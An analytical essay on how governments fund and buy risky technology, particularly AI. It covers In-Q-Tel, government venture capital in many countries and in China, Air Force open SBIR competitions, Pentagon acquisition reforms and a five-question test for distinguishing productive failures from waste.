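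It is also more important for In-Q-Tel to know whether agencies would have adopted a technology without its help. Hoyem said that 95 percent of the companies it backs had never done business with the federal government. Some of them would have done so eventually without In-Q-Tel. If its help leads an agency to buy the car counter in 2027 instead of 2029, the benefit is two extra years of use.

In-Q-Tel's agencies could estimate this better than outsiders could. In-Q-Tel looks into about 1,000 companies a year and invests in 50 or 60, so it must narrowly reject quite a few. The agencies could check how often they later bought products from those rejected companies, and how long it took. The comparison would be imperfect because In-Q-Tel presumably picks the companies it expects agencies to want, but it would be much more informative than the ratio of private to public money.

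### Public investors in 25 countries

*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) studied 21,852 companies in 25 countries that first received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a company as successful if it sold shares to the public or another company bought it, unless the price was known to be less than investors had put in. About 19 percent of companies with some government-sponsored funding succeeded, compared with 15 percent of those with only private funding.

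Companies did better than privately funded ones if a moderate share of their money came from government-sponsored investors, and worse if most of it did, after adjustment for country, industry and year. The worse performance came largely from years when private venture capital was plentiful, while companies did better only where governments supported investment firms they did not own.

The pattern might instead reflect government-sponsored investors choosing better or worse companies. To account for this, the three economists used differences in how much government-sponsored capital was available in each country and year, which no single company controls, and the pattern remained. This does not fully settle the question, because governments may expand such funding at the same time as they help companies in other ways.

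Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015) report that companies with both government-sponsored and private venture funding raised more money than those with only private funding, and that this extra money accounted for most of their greater success. Countries with more government-sponsored funding also had more venture-backed companies and more money per company. This suggests that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it. Canada may be an exception. In *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital*, Brander, Egan and Hellmann (2008) found signs that public money crowded out private money there and that government-backed investors gave companies less effective help. More than half of the Canadian companies in the 2015 study had government-sponsored funding, compared with about 5 percent of American ones, so public investors in Canada may have been competing with private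 investors for the same deals.

In-Q-Tel takes small stakes alongside private investors, and the government does not own it. Both features were associated with good results in these studies. But the studies measured results by whether investors could sell their shares, which In-Q-Tel treats as secondary.

### China's government funds and AI

China has invested far more government venture capital in AI than any other country. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced the investments of 1,863 government funds through several layers of intermediate funds and found that they put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

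The government funds chose companies that looked weaker. On average, companies backed by private funds had produced three times as much software at the time of investment. The government-backed companies then increased their output by about 500 percent by the end of 2023, faster than the privately backed ones. But it is easier to grow quickly from a low base. For example, a company that goes from two programs to 12 has grown by 500 percent, while one that goes from six to 24 has grown by 300 percent and still has twice as many. The privately backed companies produced more software in total. Counting programs also doesn't measure whether anyone used them.

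Private investors also funded 4,115 of the AI companies that had government money. The government had invested first in about 71 percent of them, which Beraja and colleagues see as a sign that private investors valued its choices. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly than when the government's money had come through another fund. This difference was larger for companies with little software.

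That is fairly good evidence that the government's choices carried information. But the 71 percent figure leaves out the 5,508 companies that received no private money. With them included, private money followed government money in only about 30 percent of cases. Government funds may also just invest earlier in a company's life. And investors may value a government stake because it promises political protection, which would help the company without improving its technology.

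Some of the "private" money that followed the Chinese government's may also have come from the state. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, reports that state-controlled and partly state-owned institutions supplied more than 80 percent of the money committed to Chinese private equity and venture capital as of mid-2024.

Beraja and colleagues warn against drawing general lessons. They write that it is still unclear whether the innovation was worth the cost, and that officials' wide discretion creates a risk of corruption. Critics of state investment often cite China's earlier semiconductor funds, which suffered from widespread corruption and waste. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* acknowledges this but argues that China has since changed its approach.

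The study's case for public investors is strongest in places that private investors neglect. Private funds cluster in China's rich coastal regions, and restrictions on movement keep some founders from moving there. Government funds are spread much more evenly, so one in a poor province may find a good company that investors in Shanghai don't know about.

### China's rule on judging losses

Officials who run such funds fear visible failure, as officials elsewhere do. In January 2025 China's central government tried to reduce this fear. Article 16 of the General Office of the State Council's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) says that evaluators should tolerate normal investment risks and should not judge a fund simply by the profit or loss of a single project or year. It also encourages governments to exempt officials from liability for losses if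 they investigated the investment properly and followed the rules.

This is one of the clearest official statements of why a portfolio should be judged as a whole. Even so, judging a whole fund does not fully protect a good manager. A fund with ten of the risky projects from the earlier example has a 60 percent chance of having no winner, even though such funds make money on average. A fair evaluation would have to cover more projects or consider how the manager chose them. The exemption from liability does depend on the manager's conduct, but it may encourage officials to collect paperwork that proves their diligence instead of finding unusual companies.

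Much also depends on how local governments apply the rules, since the document only encourages them to create exemptions. It also orders strict financial discipline, and another policy in June 2026 tightened supervision of private investment funds. Zhang and Zhang, in *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, describe compliance and controllable risk as rigid requirements for government funds. Officials who hear both messages may well decide that it is safer to be cautious.

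The rules are also meant to limit waste. Under them, governments should not set up funds to lure companies from one another, and should not compete with private investors for profits.

### Where public risk-taking still adds something

The CIA founded In-Q-Tel in 1999 to get technology that start-ups had little interest in selling to it. Money is now much less scarce. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to make up to about $740 billion in capital investments that year, much of it in data centers for AI. In-Q-Tel's yearly $100 million equals a little over an hour of that spending. Even in defense technology, investors made 290 deals worth nearly $9.5 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026).

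Public money is unlikely to make much difference to companies that build general-purpose AI or the systems for running it. When Sherwood News examined In-Q-Tel's publicly listed AI companies in 2024, the largest group, at 28 percent, provided infrastructure for hosting or deploying models. One of In-Q-Tel's most successful investments was in Databricks, a data and AI company it backed in 2016. Databricks later reached a value of $43 billion, but In-Q-Tel's money probably mattered little to the company's growth. The investment may still have been worthwhile if it helped agencies use the product earlier or more safely.

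An agency can often offer an AI company something more valuable than cash. No private investor can give the car-counting company classified photographs, or analysts who know what a camouflaged launcher looks like. A public investor can also back companies in places with few private investors, and products whose only buyers are a few government offices. Private money would not be enough in any of these cases.

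In-Q-Tel is now moving toward fewer and larger investments in areas such as autonomous systems. Bowsher told Axios that there would be "a couple of huge winners" among companies that build cheap unmanned systems. That may be true, but nobody knows which companies will win, so it is a better argument for spreading the money widely. The case for fewer investments is stronger if adoption is the main obstacle, because an organization with about 180 employees can follow 20 products through an agency's approvals much more closely than 60.

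A public investor could make its additionality easier to judge by writing down, before each investment, what it expects to happen without its money. If the staff predict that the car-counting company will run out of cash within a year, but similar companies they turned down keep raising millions, they are overestimating how much their money matters.

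## Open funding against purchase to fixed requirements

Most government purchases start from a written requirement, for good reason. Suppose an agency orders software that must detect 95 percent of the vehicles in a set of test photographs, and the company delivers software that detects 80 percent. The agency can refuse to pay, and an auditor can check years later whether it was right to. If the agency had instead funded ten research teams and all ten had failed, the auditor would have to decide whether a program manager's hunches had been reasonable.

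A published requirement also makes competition fairer, because every company bids for the same thing. A losing company can compare the winning bid with the requirement and file a protest if the agency broke its own rules. At ARPA-E, a program director can fund a low-scoring proposal because it looks promising, and outsiders would have trouble telling that decision from one made to help a friend. Officials can also rig a requirement, for example by describing a product that only one company sells, but other companies can read the published requirement.

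Conservative acquisition also works with ordinary staff. The ARPA model depends on hiring exceptional people and trusting their judgment, and an agency that buys thousands of products a year can't staff every purchase that way.

The best evidence for caution comes from weapons programs that started with immature technology. In the defense act for fiscal 2016, Congress created a faster route for buying weapons, the middle tier of acquisition. The Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of the most expensive programs on this route. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and some of the fast programs slowed down later because they had begun with immature technology. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that GAO made only one new recommendation this year, that fast programs should start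 with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately.

An agency has good reason to keep risky technology out of a large purchase, but it can still fund the technology separately. If a new sensor fails in a $3 million research project, the agency loses $3 million. If the sensor fails after the agency has ordered the aircraft that will carry it, the whole aircraft program may be delayed.

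### What fixed requirements cost

The average time the Pentagon's large weapon programs take to deliver a major new capability has risen to more than 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise further. An AI requirement written 12 years ago would predate today's language models, although software should take much less time to deliver than weapons.

It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from fixed requirements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) partly blames the delay on a budget process that makes the Pentagon secure long-term funding before it knows what the military needs. Leading companies, by contrast, change their cost and schedule goals as their customers' needs change. GAO criticizes the Pentagon both for fixing its plans too early and for starting with technology that isn't ready. An agency could avoid both mistakes by waiting to write detailed requirements until a prototype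 has shown what is possible.

Fixed requirements may also leave the government with fewer suppliers. The *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) counts 51 main defense contractors just after the Cold War and five today. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) found that 225 contractors from the late 1970s had merged into six by 2019, while their share of Pentagon contract spending stayed at roughly 35 percent. In 1976, these companies' patents received 17 percent more citations from outside the group than the average patent in the same field and year, but by 2019 they received 60 percent fewer.

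These trends have several causes, including complex regulations and a shift of new technology toward civilian markets, so they don't show that fixed requirements drove companies away. But fixed requirements make it hard for an agency to learn about products it hasn't thought of. For example, a start-up that counts cars for retailers has no reason to read a call for bids on missile-launcher detection.

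### The Air Force's open calls

The best direct comparison between asking for a specific product and asking for ideas comes from the US Air Force, which gives small companies research awards through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program. Traditionally, it asked for very specific products, such as a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

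The open and conventional competitions ran side by side, with the same review process and sometimes the same reviewers. An open award paid about $50,000 for three months' work, and a conventional one paid $150,000 for nine. Winners of either could then apply for a second award of $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype. An open competition drew 275 proposals on average and funded about half, while a conventional one drew 14 and funded about a sixth.

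Reviewers scored each proposal's technology, team and commercial potential, and the Air Force funded those whose total score was above a cutoff set by its budget. Howell and colleagues could therefore compare companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which evaluators of ARPA-E can't do because they have no such cutoff. They found no bunching of scores just above the cutoff, which would have suggested that reviewers were pushing favored companies over it. Companies on either side of the cutoff also had similar records before the award.

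The main analysis covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to open competitions and 1,227 to conventional ones. The researchers gave more weight to companies near the award cutoff and followed all of them until January 2023. The table shows effects in percentage points, and its last column includes an approximate 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the study's standard errors.

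| Later result | All applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award | Difference (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 | 20.0 (1 to 39) |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 | −0.6 | 12.4 (1 to 24) |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 | 17.6 (4 to 31) |
| Highly original patent | 3.6% | +7.0 | −1.4 | 8.4 (3 to 14) |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | −0.7 | +9.3 | −10.0 (−20 to 0) |

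(A patent counts as highly original if it draws on earlier patents from an unusually wide range of fields.)

Companies that won an open award were more likely to get a defense contract, venture capital and patents. A conventional award had no clear benefit except that it probably helped companies win more SBIR awards. Policymakers have worried for years about "SBIR mills", companies that live on repeated awards and sell very little. The open program seems to have avoided this problem so far, though it is much younger.

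These estimates are very uncertain. The 20-point difference in defense contracts could be as small as 1 point, and nearly half of it comes from the apparent harm done by conventional awards, which could easily be chance. The 11.4-point gain from open awards is more reliable, with a plausible range of about 2 to 21 points. At 11.4 points, 100 open awards cost $5 million and bring in about 11 additional companies, or roughly $440,000 per company. Across the plausible range, the cost per company ranges from $240,000 to $2.7 million, before counting any second awards.

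Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. Among companies with more than the median of five employees, winning a conventional award apparently made a later defense contract 31 percentage points less likely. Among smaller companies, it made one 17 points more likely, though that result was not statistically significant. Such opposite effects have no obvious explanation and probably reflect noise. When Howell and colleagues used all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the difference in defense contracts between open and conventional awards fell to 9 points, but the estimate was more precise.

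The measure of defense contracts is also fairly loose. The researchers call it technology adoption, but they counted any contract above $50,000, even one for a different product. Such a contract is therefore better evidence that a company entered the defense market than that the military used the technology in its proposal. Two of the researchers also had ties to the Pentagon. Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Howell was an unpaid special government employee for the research.

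### Did openness help, or just new applicants?

Open competitions attracted different companies than conventional ones did. About 20 percent of applicants were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, Boston or New York, compared with 12 percent in conventional competitions, and 10 percent already had venture capital, compared with 2 percent. Open awards might have worked better only because they went to companies that were better able to benefit from them. Howell and colleagues tested this possibility in three ways.

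Adjusting for each company's age, size and type of technology changed the results very little. The researchers also used the variety of proposals to identify conventional competitions that were more open than usual. In the most varied third, winning increased the chance of a patent by 6 to 7 percentage points more than it did in the rest. The same comparison showed no clear difference in venture capital, and only weak signs of one in defense contracts.

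The most convincing check used 507 companies that had applied to a conventional competition before they applied to an open one. Winning the open award increased their chance of a later defense contract by 15 or 16 percentage points. The gain in venture capital was about 6 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. So openness probably helps existing applicants win defense contracts, while some of the effect on venture capital may depend on attracting start-ups.

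An earlier study by Howell supports this. It found strong benefits from SBIR awards made by the Department of Energy, which asks for proposals on subjects as broad as "Rare Earth Elements and Critical Minerals". But the department also gives more of its awards to newcomers, which could explain part of the difference.

The open program's most famous winner is Anduril, a military technology company founded in 2017. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023, and in 2024 the Air Force picked it as one of two companies to build a new combat drone. But Anduril had venture capital and was already trying to sell to the military, so it would very likely have won military contracts without the open award. Its success is therefore much weaker evidence of the program's effect than the comparison at the cutoff.

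### What the study means for failure tolerance

Howell and colleagues compared two ways of deciding what to fund, not a tolerant funder with a strict one. Both programs paid for research that might fail, and the researchers report no difference in how the Air Force treated companies or officials when research failed. The conventional program was also less conservative than an ordinary purchase, because it paid for research on a specified product rather than for the finished product.

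The study is still indirectly relevant to tolerating failure. An official who invites any idea can't know what will arrive and must accept that the Air Force will have no use for many of the projects it funds. The Air Force made this affordable by keeping the awards small and short. Each open award was in effect a trial, and three cost as much as one conventional award. An official who expected to be blamed for each useless report would probably prefer to ask for the silver paint replacement.

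The study gives no separate results for AI. For defense contracts, the difference between open and conventional awards was 16 points among companies outside aerospace and defense, compared with 9 in the full set of proposals. That is encouraging for AI, since most AI companies sell mainly to civilian customers. But the researchers knew the industry of only about half the companies. The awards also predate the current AI boom, and $50,000 probably does less for a company that investors are eager to fund.

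In 2022, Congress required every part of the Defense Department with an SBIR program to hold at least one open competition a year.

### The Pentagon's reforms

In November 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan to buy weapons and software in a similar way. Under the plan, the Department of War will describe a military problem and let companies propose and demonstrate solutions. A company whose demonstration succeeds can then win a contract to develop and produce its system. The department also intends to buy equipment that is available sooner, even when it does "not meet every requirement."

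The main organizational change is a new kind of official, the portfolio acquisition executive, who oversees a group of related programs. This executive has more authority to move money between programs and change requirements, and supervises contracting, testing and engineering staff. GovCIO Media's *DOW's Acquisition Overhaul* reports that the Navy has already set up five such offices, and describes a speaker's argument that a single failed program used to end careers, which taught the whole workforce to avoid risk. An executive with ten programs should find it easier to keep their career if one fails.

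This protection has limits. The managers of individual programs work under the executive and could still take the blame. The programs in a portfolio are also related, so they may fail together. And unlike a failed research project, a failed purchase can leave soldiers without equipment they were expecting.

The strategy includes a mandate to "accept more risk", but it does not promise to protect people whose risks fail. The Department of War plans to reward managers for "risks that result in successful outcomes". In Manso's model, a reward for eventual success works best when early failure carries no penalty. Under the department's plan, a manager who takes a sensible risk and fails gets no reward, and the new system is also meant to penalize delays. A manager who could lose pay or standing over a delay has good reason to choose the method most likely to finish on time. The law firm Holland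 & Knight (2025) describes the reform's guiding principle as "speed to capability", which officials can pursue without trying anything new.

The department also wants program leaders to stay in their jobs longer, which is the opposite of DARPA's approach. Longer terms would make it easier to hold leaders responsible for results. They would also give leaders more past decisions to defend, which may make them slower to end a failing program.

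Some of the reforms weaken the protections that make conservative acquisition attractive. The department wants Congress to let it take back profit from an existing contractor that files a protest, keeps its contract while the protest is pending, and then loses. That could discourage protests meant only to delay a rival. But managers with more discretion have more opportunity for favoritism, and protests are one of the few ways a losing company can expose it. The proposal probably wouldn't deter newcomers, since they have no existing contract.

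### The 2026 AI strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on January 9 in which Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", ranging from AI agents for battle management to giving three million staff access to leading AI models. Each project has one accountable leader, who must report progress monthly and demonstrate the system to its users within six months. Hegseth called for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement".

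The strategy directs officials to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion when buying models. A board that meets monthly can waive any rule not set by law. Continued funding for a system will depend mainly on how much people use it and how much it helps the mission.

Funding based on use gives the department a simple way to abandon products that nobody wants. But like In-Q-Tel's count of adoptions, it may favor convenient products over important ones. A tool for planning evacuations might sit idle for two years and then save many lives. A good measure of mission impact would correct for this, but impact is much harder to measure than use. Like early tests tied to payment, the six-month deadline may also discourage better but slower methods.

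In the memo's most controversial passage, which concerns AI systems that people already rely on, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which in AI usually means how reliably a system does what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting flaws in deployed systems as well as in experiments. The usual argument for tolerating failure does not apply to a deployed system that helps choose targets.

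The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy, which calls for AI on warships and with Marine units, repeats this judgment about risk. Congress has limited how far officials can act on it. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* points out that the defense act for fiscal 2026 sets binding rules while Hegseth, in his memo, demands wartime speed. The board can't waive those rules, because they are law.

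### Who pays when a project fails

A contract can move the cost of failure from the agency to the company. Suppose a company must build a $1 million prototype of the vehicle finder, which has a 50 percent chance of showing that the method works. If it does, finishing the software costs another $3 million and is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, the project stops. The table compares three contracts under which such a company would break even on average. The last column shows what would happen to a company that secretly knows its chance is only 20 percent.

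| Contract | Total payment if the prototype fails | Total payment if the software works | Agency's average payment | Average loss for the weak company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays all costs | $1 million | $4 million | $2.5 million | None |
| Agency pays $500,000 for the tested prototype and the rest on delivery | $500,000 | $4.5 million | $2.5 million | $300,000 |
| Agency pays only on delivery | Nothing | $5 million | $2.5 million | $600,000 |

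The agency pays the same on average under all three contracts, because a company that bears the risk has to charge more when it succeeds. In practice, the company would probably also charge a premium for taking the risk. Shifting the risk to the company protects the agency against weak proposals, since a company that expects to fail has less reason to apply.

The disadvantage of paying only on delivery is that some good companies can't afford to bid. A start-up with $1 million in the bank would go bankrupt if it took the delivery-only contract and its prototype failed, while a large contractor could easily absorb the loss. An agency that wants more suppliers should therefore be careful about paying only for success.

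A fixed payment for each milestone is a reasonable compromise if the milestone produces useful information. For the vehicle finder, the agency could pay the $500,000 once the prototype has been tested on photographs the company has never seen, whatever the score. The agency would then learn whether to continue, and the company would have no reason to hide a bad result. If the agency paid for a progress report instead, it might learn very little.

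Prototype agreements usually take the form of "other transactions", which Congress first allowed DARPA to make in 1989. Since March 2025 they have been one of the Pentagon's default ways of buying software, and the department now wants to use them more widely, for prototypes and the production that follows. The prospect of a production contract can be a bigger reward than any payment for the prototype. Yeon-Koo Che, Elisabetta Iossa and Patrick Rey compared cash prizes with follow-on contracts in a theoretical paper that Howell and colleagues cite, and concluded that giving the follow-on contract to the company that had the idea works best for unsolicited proposals.

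By the time the prototype works, the agency may have only one possible supplier. The AI strategy partly addresses this risk by requiring AI systems to have documented interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. Documented interfaces would also make it easier to drop a model that had fallen behind.

### Paying only for savings

In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI office began a pilot that moves nearly all the financial risk to the vendor. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model*, reports that the agreement with Red Cell Partners, a firm that builds and funds start-ups, is worth up to $100 million in its first year. Red Cell pays all the upfront costs. If one of its companies uses AI to cut the cost of an existing contract, the company keeps part of the savings and can sell further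 services. Red Cell gives the hypothetical example of an AI auditor that lets the Air Force cancel expensive consulting contracts.

Paying a company a share of the savings is attractive because the government shouldn't lose much money if the AI doesn't work, but it is hard to determine how much the AI saved. Suppose an AI auditor replaces a $10 million Air Force consulting contract and the remaining work costs $2 million. The recorded saving is $8 million, and a company entitled to a quarter of it gets $2 million. But if the Air Force would have cut the contract to $5 million anyway, the AI saved only $3 million, and the company's $2 million is two-thirds of that. This could easily happen, because the Pentagon has been canceling consulting contracts since early 2025.

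The Air Force could also lose more than the recorded saving if the AI auditor misses billing errors that the consultants would have caught. Someone independent would need to check a sample of the audits, preferably before the Air Force cancels the old contract and loses the people who know how to do the work.

The pilot also shows why fair competition matters. A Red Cell spokesperson told Vincent that the firm's founder had worked on the contract for about two years, and that the idea came from talks between the firm and a Navy technology office. One of the firm's partners is Mark Esper, a former defense secretary. None of this is evidence of favoritism, and a new kind of contract has to start with someone. But a company without those connections would have found it much harder to get the idea adopted.

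The pilot has no results yet. A Pentagon official said the department would judge it by mission outcomes, cost efficiency and practicality, and might extend it to other uses.

### Which AI purchases suit each approach

Fixed requirements suit AI products that already work and are sold by several companies, such as software for transcribing interviews or translating routine documents. An agency can test rival products on its own material and buy the cheapest one that passes. It should specify the result it needs, such as a maximum error rate, and let companies choose the model. A requirement that names a particular model could be out of date before delivery.

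Open calls work better than fixed requirements when an agency doesn't know what companies can offer. Small awards let the agency and a company find out cheaply whether they suit each other. Most awards will probably lead to nothing, so the agency should keep them small enough that it can afford to lose the money.

If an agency knows what it wants but nobody knows how to build it, it can describe the problem and pay rival teams in stages. For example, it could do this for software that finds camouflaged vehicles in classified photographs. Once one team's software passes the test, the agency can switch to a conventional contract with a fixed price, a deadline and a required accuracy. This follows GAO's advice to develop immature technology separately from the main purchase.

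Paying for savings suits repetitive office work whose current cost is well known. It would be a poor way to buy the vehicle finder, which might save no money. The finder would mainly help analysts find vehicles in photographs they never had time to examine.

General-purpose AI agents are the hardest to buy to fixed requirements, because their abilities change with each new model and no list of requirements can cover everything people will ask them to do. An agency could buy them on short contracts, repeat its tests with every new version, and keep the right to switch suppliers. It could still fix some requirements in advance, such as which actions always need a person's approval.

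The right choice also depends on who works at the agency. An official with no technical training can check whether transcription software meets an error limit, but may not be able to tell an original proposal from a foolish one. An agency without people who can make that judgment will probably do better with fixed requirements until it hires some, even if a better-staffed agency would choose an open call for the same problem.

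## Telling a productive failure from waste

An agency that funds risky AI projects will have many failures to explain, whatever funding method it uses. Some are productive failures, meaning that the project was worth trying given what was known at the start, and its results were clear, recorded and usable. Others are waste. An outsider can't tell the two apart by the outcome alone, because in both cases the agency has spent the money and has no working software.

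### Existing standards

The simplest standard is IARPA's condition that the work be sound and the results fully documented. IARPA's *Organization* page included this condition in 2013, and its website still had a version of it in 2020, but the agency's current description of itself leaves it out. IARPA also paid for the evidence. Its director said in 2017 that a quarter of the budget went to testing and evaluation, according to Government Executive. But a project can meet this condition and still have been a bad idea from the start, or have cost far more than the answer was worth.

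Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programs at DARPA and IARPA and then helped set up ARPA-H, proposed a broader standard in the essay *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A failure is intelligible if the agency understands it well enough to find a way forward. Russell distinguishes technical failures from mistakes, and thinks that an agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of playing it too safe. Russell says nobody should celebrate failures that are "immeasurable, born of sloppiness, carelessness, expediency, low standards, or incompetence". Russell presents this as a prediction about what makes these agencies work, and expects some of the essay's predictions to be wrong.

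Research on companies gives more detailed criteria. *Learning Through Failure* (Sitkin, 1992) developed the idea of an intelligent failure. *Are you squandering your intelligent failures?* (McGrath, 2023) summarizes the criteria: the work is carefully planned, its outcome is uncertain, its scale is modest, people respond quickly to the result, and some of what they learn is familiar enough to help other parts of the organization. *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (Edmondson, 2011) separates intelligent failures from preventable ones in routine work and unavoidable ones in complex systems such as hospitals. *Intelligent Failures vs. Costly Mistakes* (Edmondson, 2023) gives a shorter test: an intelligent failure comes from pursuing a goal in new territory, is guided by a hypothesis, and is as small as possible.

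An AI trial should be as small as possible while still showing clearly whether the method works, because a trial that is too small can make a good method look hopeless.

### Five questions

A funder can combine these standards into five questions about a failed project:

1. Was the project worth trying, given what people knew at the time?
2. Could its trial give a clear answer?
3. Did spending stop soon after the answer?
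4. Did the team record the result, and did anyone use it?
5. Did the loss stay within a limit set beforehand?

Whether a project was worth trying depends on its chance of success and its potential value when it began. A 10 percent chance of software worth $60 million justifies spending $3 million, even though the project will probably fail. After a project fails, the decision to fund it tends to look worse than it was. Russell cites the poker champion Annie Duke, who calls judging a decision by its outcome "resulting". An agency can reduce this bias by giving reviewers only the original proposals, with successes and failures mixed together.

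Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA program manager, applies a stricter standard in The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA “Failures”*, arguing that a DARPA program has failed if the National Science Foundation or the NIH could have produced the same results with the same money. For AI, the more important comparison is usually with what companies would have done anyway.

A failed trial is strong evidence against an idea only if a sound idea would probably have passed. Suppose an idea has a 10 percent chance of being sound, and unsound ideas always fail. A capable team would get a sound idea to work 90 percent of the time, so its failure would lower the chance that the idea is sound from 10 percent to about 1 percent. A weak team would succeed with a sound idea only 20 percent of the time, so its failure would lower the chance only to about 8 percent. After the weak team's failure, the agency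 has paid for a trial and still doesn't know whether to try again.

A trial can also be too easy. Edmondson describes a telecommunications company that tested high-speed internet service in a suburb with educated, tech-savvy customers and unusually good service staff. The test went very well, but when the company launched the service across a large city, it missed 75 percent of its commitments and had 12,000 late orders. An AI pilot with a few enthusiastic analysts and clean data could mislead an agency in the same way.

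Edmondson also notes that engineers may sense that a project has a fatal flaw months before anyone formally calls it a failure. An agency can measure this delay by comparing its payment records with the date of the first clear evidence of the flaw.

Recording failures takes effort, and researchers get little credit for it. Steven Buchsbaum, another former DARPA program manager, told the Learning Agency that funders offer no incentive or forum for publishing data that show conclusively why a project failed. Other teams then unknowingly repeat the failure. If a failed $3 million project has a 20 percent chance of being repeated, a record that prevents the repeat is worth $600,000. For the same reason, the National Academies asked ARPA-E in 2026 to share more of what it learns from missed milestones.

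The best evidence that someone used a result is a decision that changed because of it. Edmondson gives the example of IDEO, a design firm that tried a new strategy service with a single mattress company. The client did not change its strategy, so the project failed. IDEO then hired people with business degrees and put some of its clients' managers on its teams, and the service later brought in more than a third of IDEO's revenue.

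Funders have to set a limit on losses before the project starts, because after each setback spending a little more can seem reasonable. The limit should cover time and any risk to outsiders as well as money.

### Two projects that cost $3 million

Suppose an agency funds two AI projects that both fail. In one, a team trains software on computer-generated pictures, hoping it will find real vehicles under camouflage nets. In the other, a company builds software to predict which military trucks will break down.

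| Question | Camouflage project | Truck project |
|---|---|---|
| Worth trying? | The manager wrote down a 10% chance of software worth $60 million | Nobody estimated its chances or value |
| Clear answer? | Outside testers used 2,000 new photographs. The software found 22% of hidden vehicles, against a target of 80% | The company tested it on records from one well-run base, with no target |
| Stopped soon? | Yes, within a month | No. Mechanics reported that it missed most breakdowns, but the manager extended it twice |
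| Recorded and used? | Yes. Another team read the report and dropped an $800,000 plan to make similar pictures | The final report describes "valuable lessons about engaging stakeholders" |
| Within the limit? | Yes, the limit was $3.2 million | No, the limit was $1.5 million |

The camouflage project was a productive failure. It saved another team $800,000, which was less than the project cost, but the 10 percent chance of success had already justified the spending.

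Predicting truck breakdowns may have been a reasonable idea, and the project's first $1.5 million might have been well spent if someone had tested the idea properly. The $1.5 million that the manager spent after the mechanics' reports is much harder to defend.

If the truck software had happened to work, the agency would probably have called the project a success and never looked at how the manager ran it. A funder should therefore ask at least the first three questions about its successes too. Russell suggests checking whether an agency can point to both successes and failures from the same disciplined process.

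### Why a project failed

Funders also need to know the cause of a failure, since it affects what they should do next. *Embracing Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, collects replies to Russell's essay, including one in which the executive director of the Good Science Project borrows three terms from investors. Technical risk is the risk that a project is not possible yet, execution risk is the risk that the team can't carry it out, and market risk is the risk that nobody wants the result. The director argues that agencies like DARPA should take a lot of technical risk but avoid high execution risk. AI projects also run the risk that a commercial model will overtake them.

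| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted idea | A capable team's software runs as designed but still fails on new data | Stop until better data, methods or computing power could change the answer |
| Poor execution | Bugs, missing data or staff departures explain the result, or another team gets the same method to work | Try another team if the idea still looks good |
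| Unadopted success | Outside testers confirm that the software works, but usage records show that hardly anyone opens it | Find out why before paying for more research |
| Overtaken work | A general-purpose model does as well on the project's own test for less money | Buy the model and keep the test |

Refuted ideas and poor execution are the hardest to tell apart. Edmondson notes that people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures, so the team is a poor judge. An agency could ask a second team to repeat the decisive experiment, which is often affordable in AI because the code and data already exist. In the camouflage project, the second team could also test the software on new generated pictures. If the software found vehicles in those but not in real photographs, the most likely explanation would be that the generated pictures were not realistic enough, rather than that the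 code was faulty.

Some projects that appear to have succeeded but were never adopted solved the wrong problem. RAND's 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* is based on interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, one cause the researchers found was poor communication. Leaders lacked technical skills and data scientists didn't know enough about the business, so the models could miss the target by just enough to be useless. Vehicle-finding software could be 95 percent accurate and still not help analysts who needed to know which vehicles had moved since yesterday.

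When newer technology overtakes a project, the timing of the funding decisions matters most. Elliott's text-extraction program at DARPA began before large language models could do the job, so it may have been a reasonable bet at the time. A manager who extends a project after a cheaper model has already matched it can't defend the decision that way.

### Checking a whole portfolio

An agency can learn little about its managers' judgment from one failed project, but a lot from 50 projects. Suppose managers give each of 50 projects a 10 percent chance of success. If they are right and the projects are independent, the agency should expect five successes. It would get between two and nine about 94 percent of the time, and none only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). An agency with no successes should therefore suspect that its managers were overconfident.

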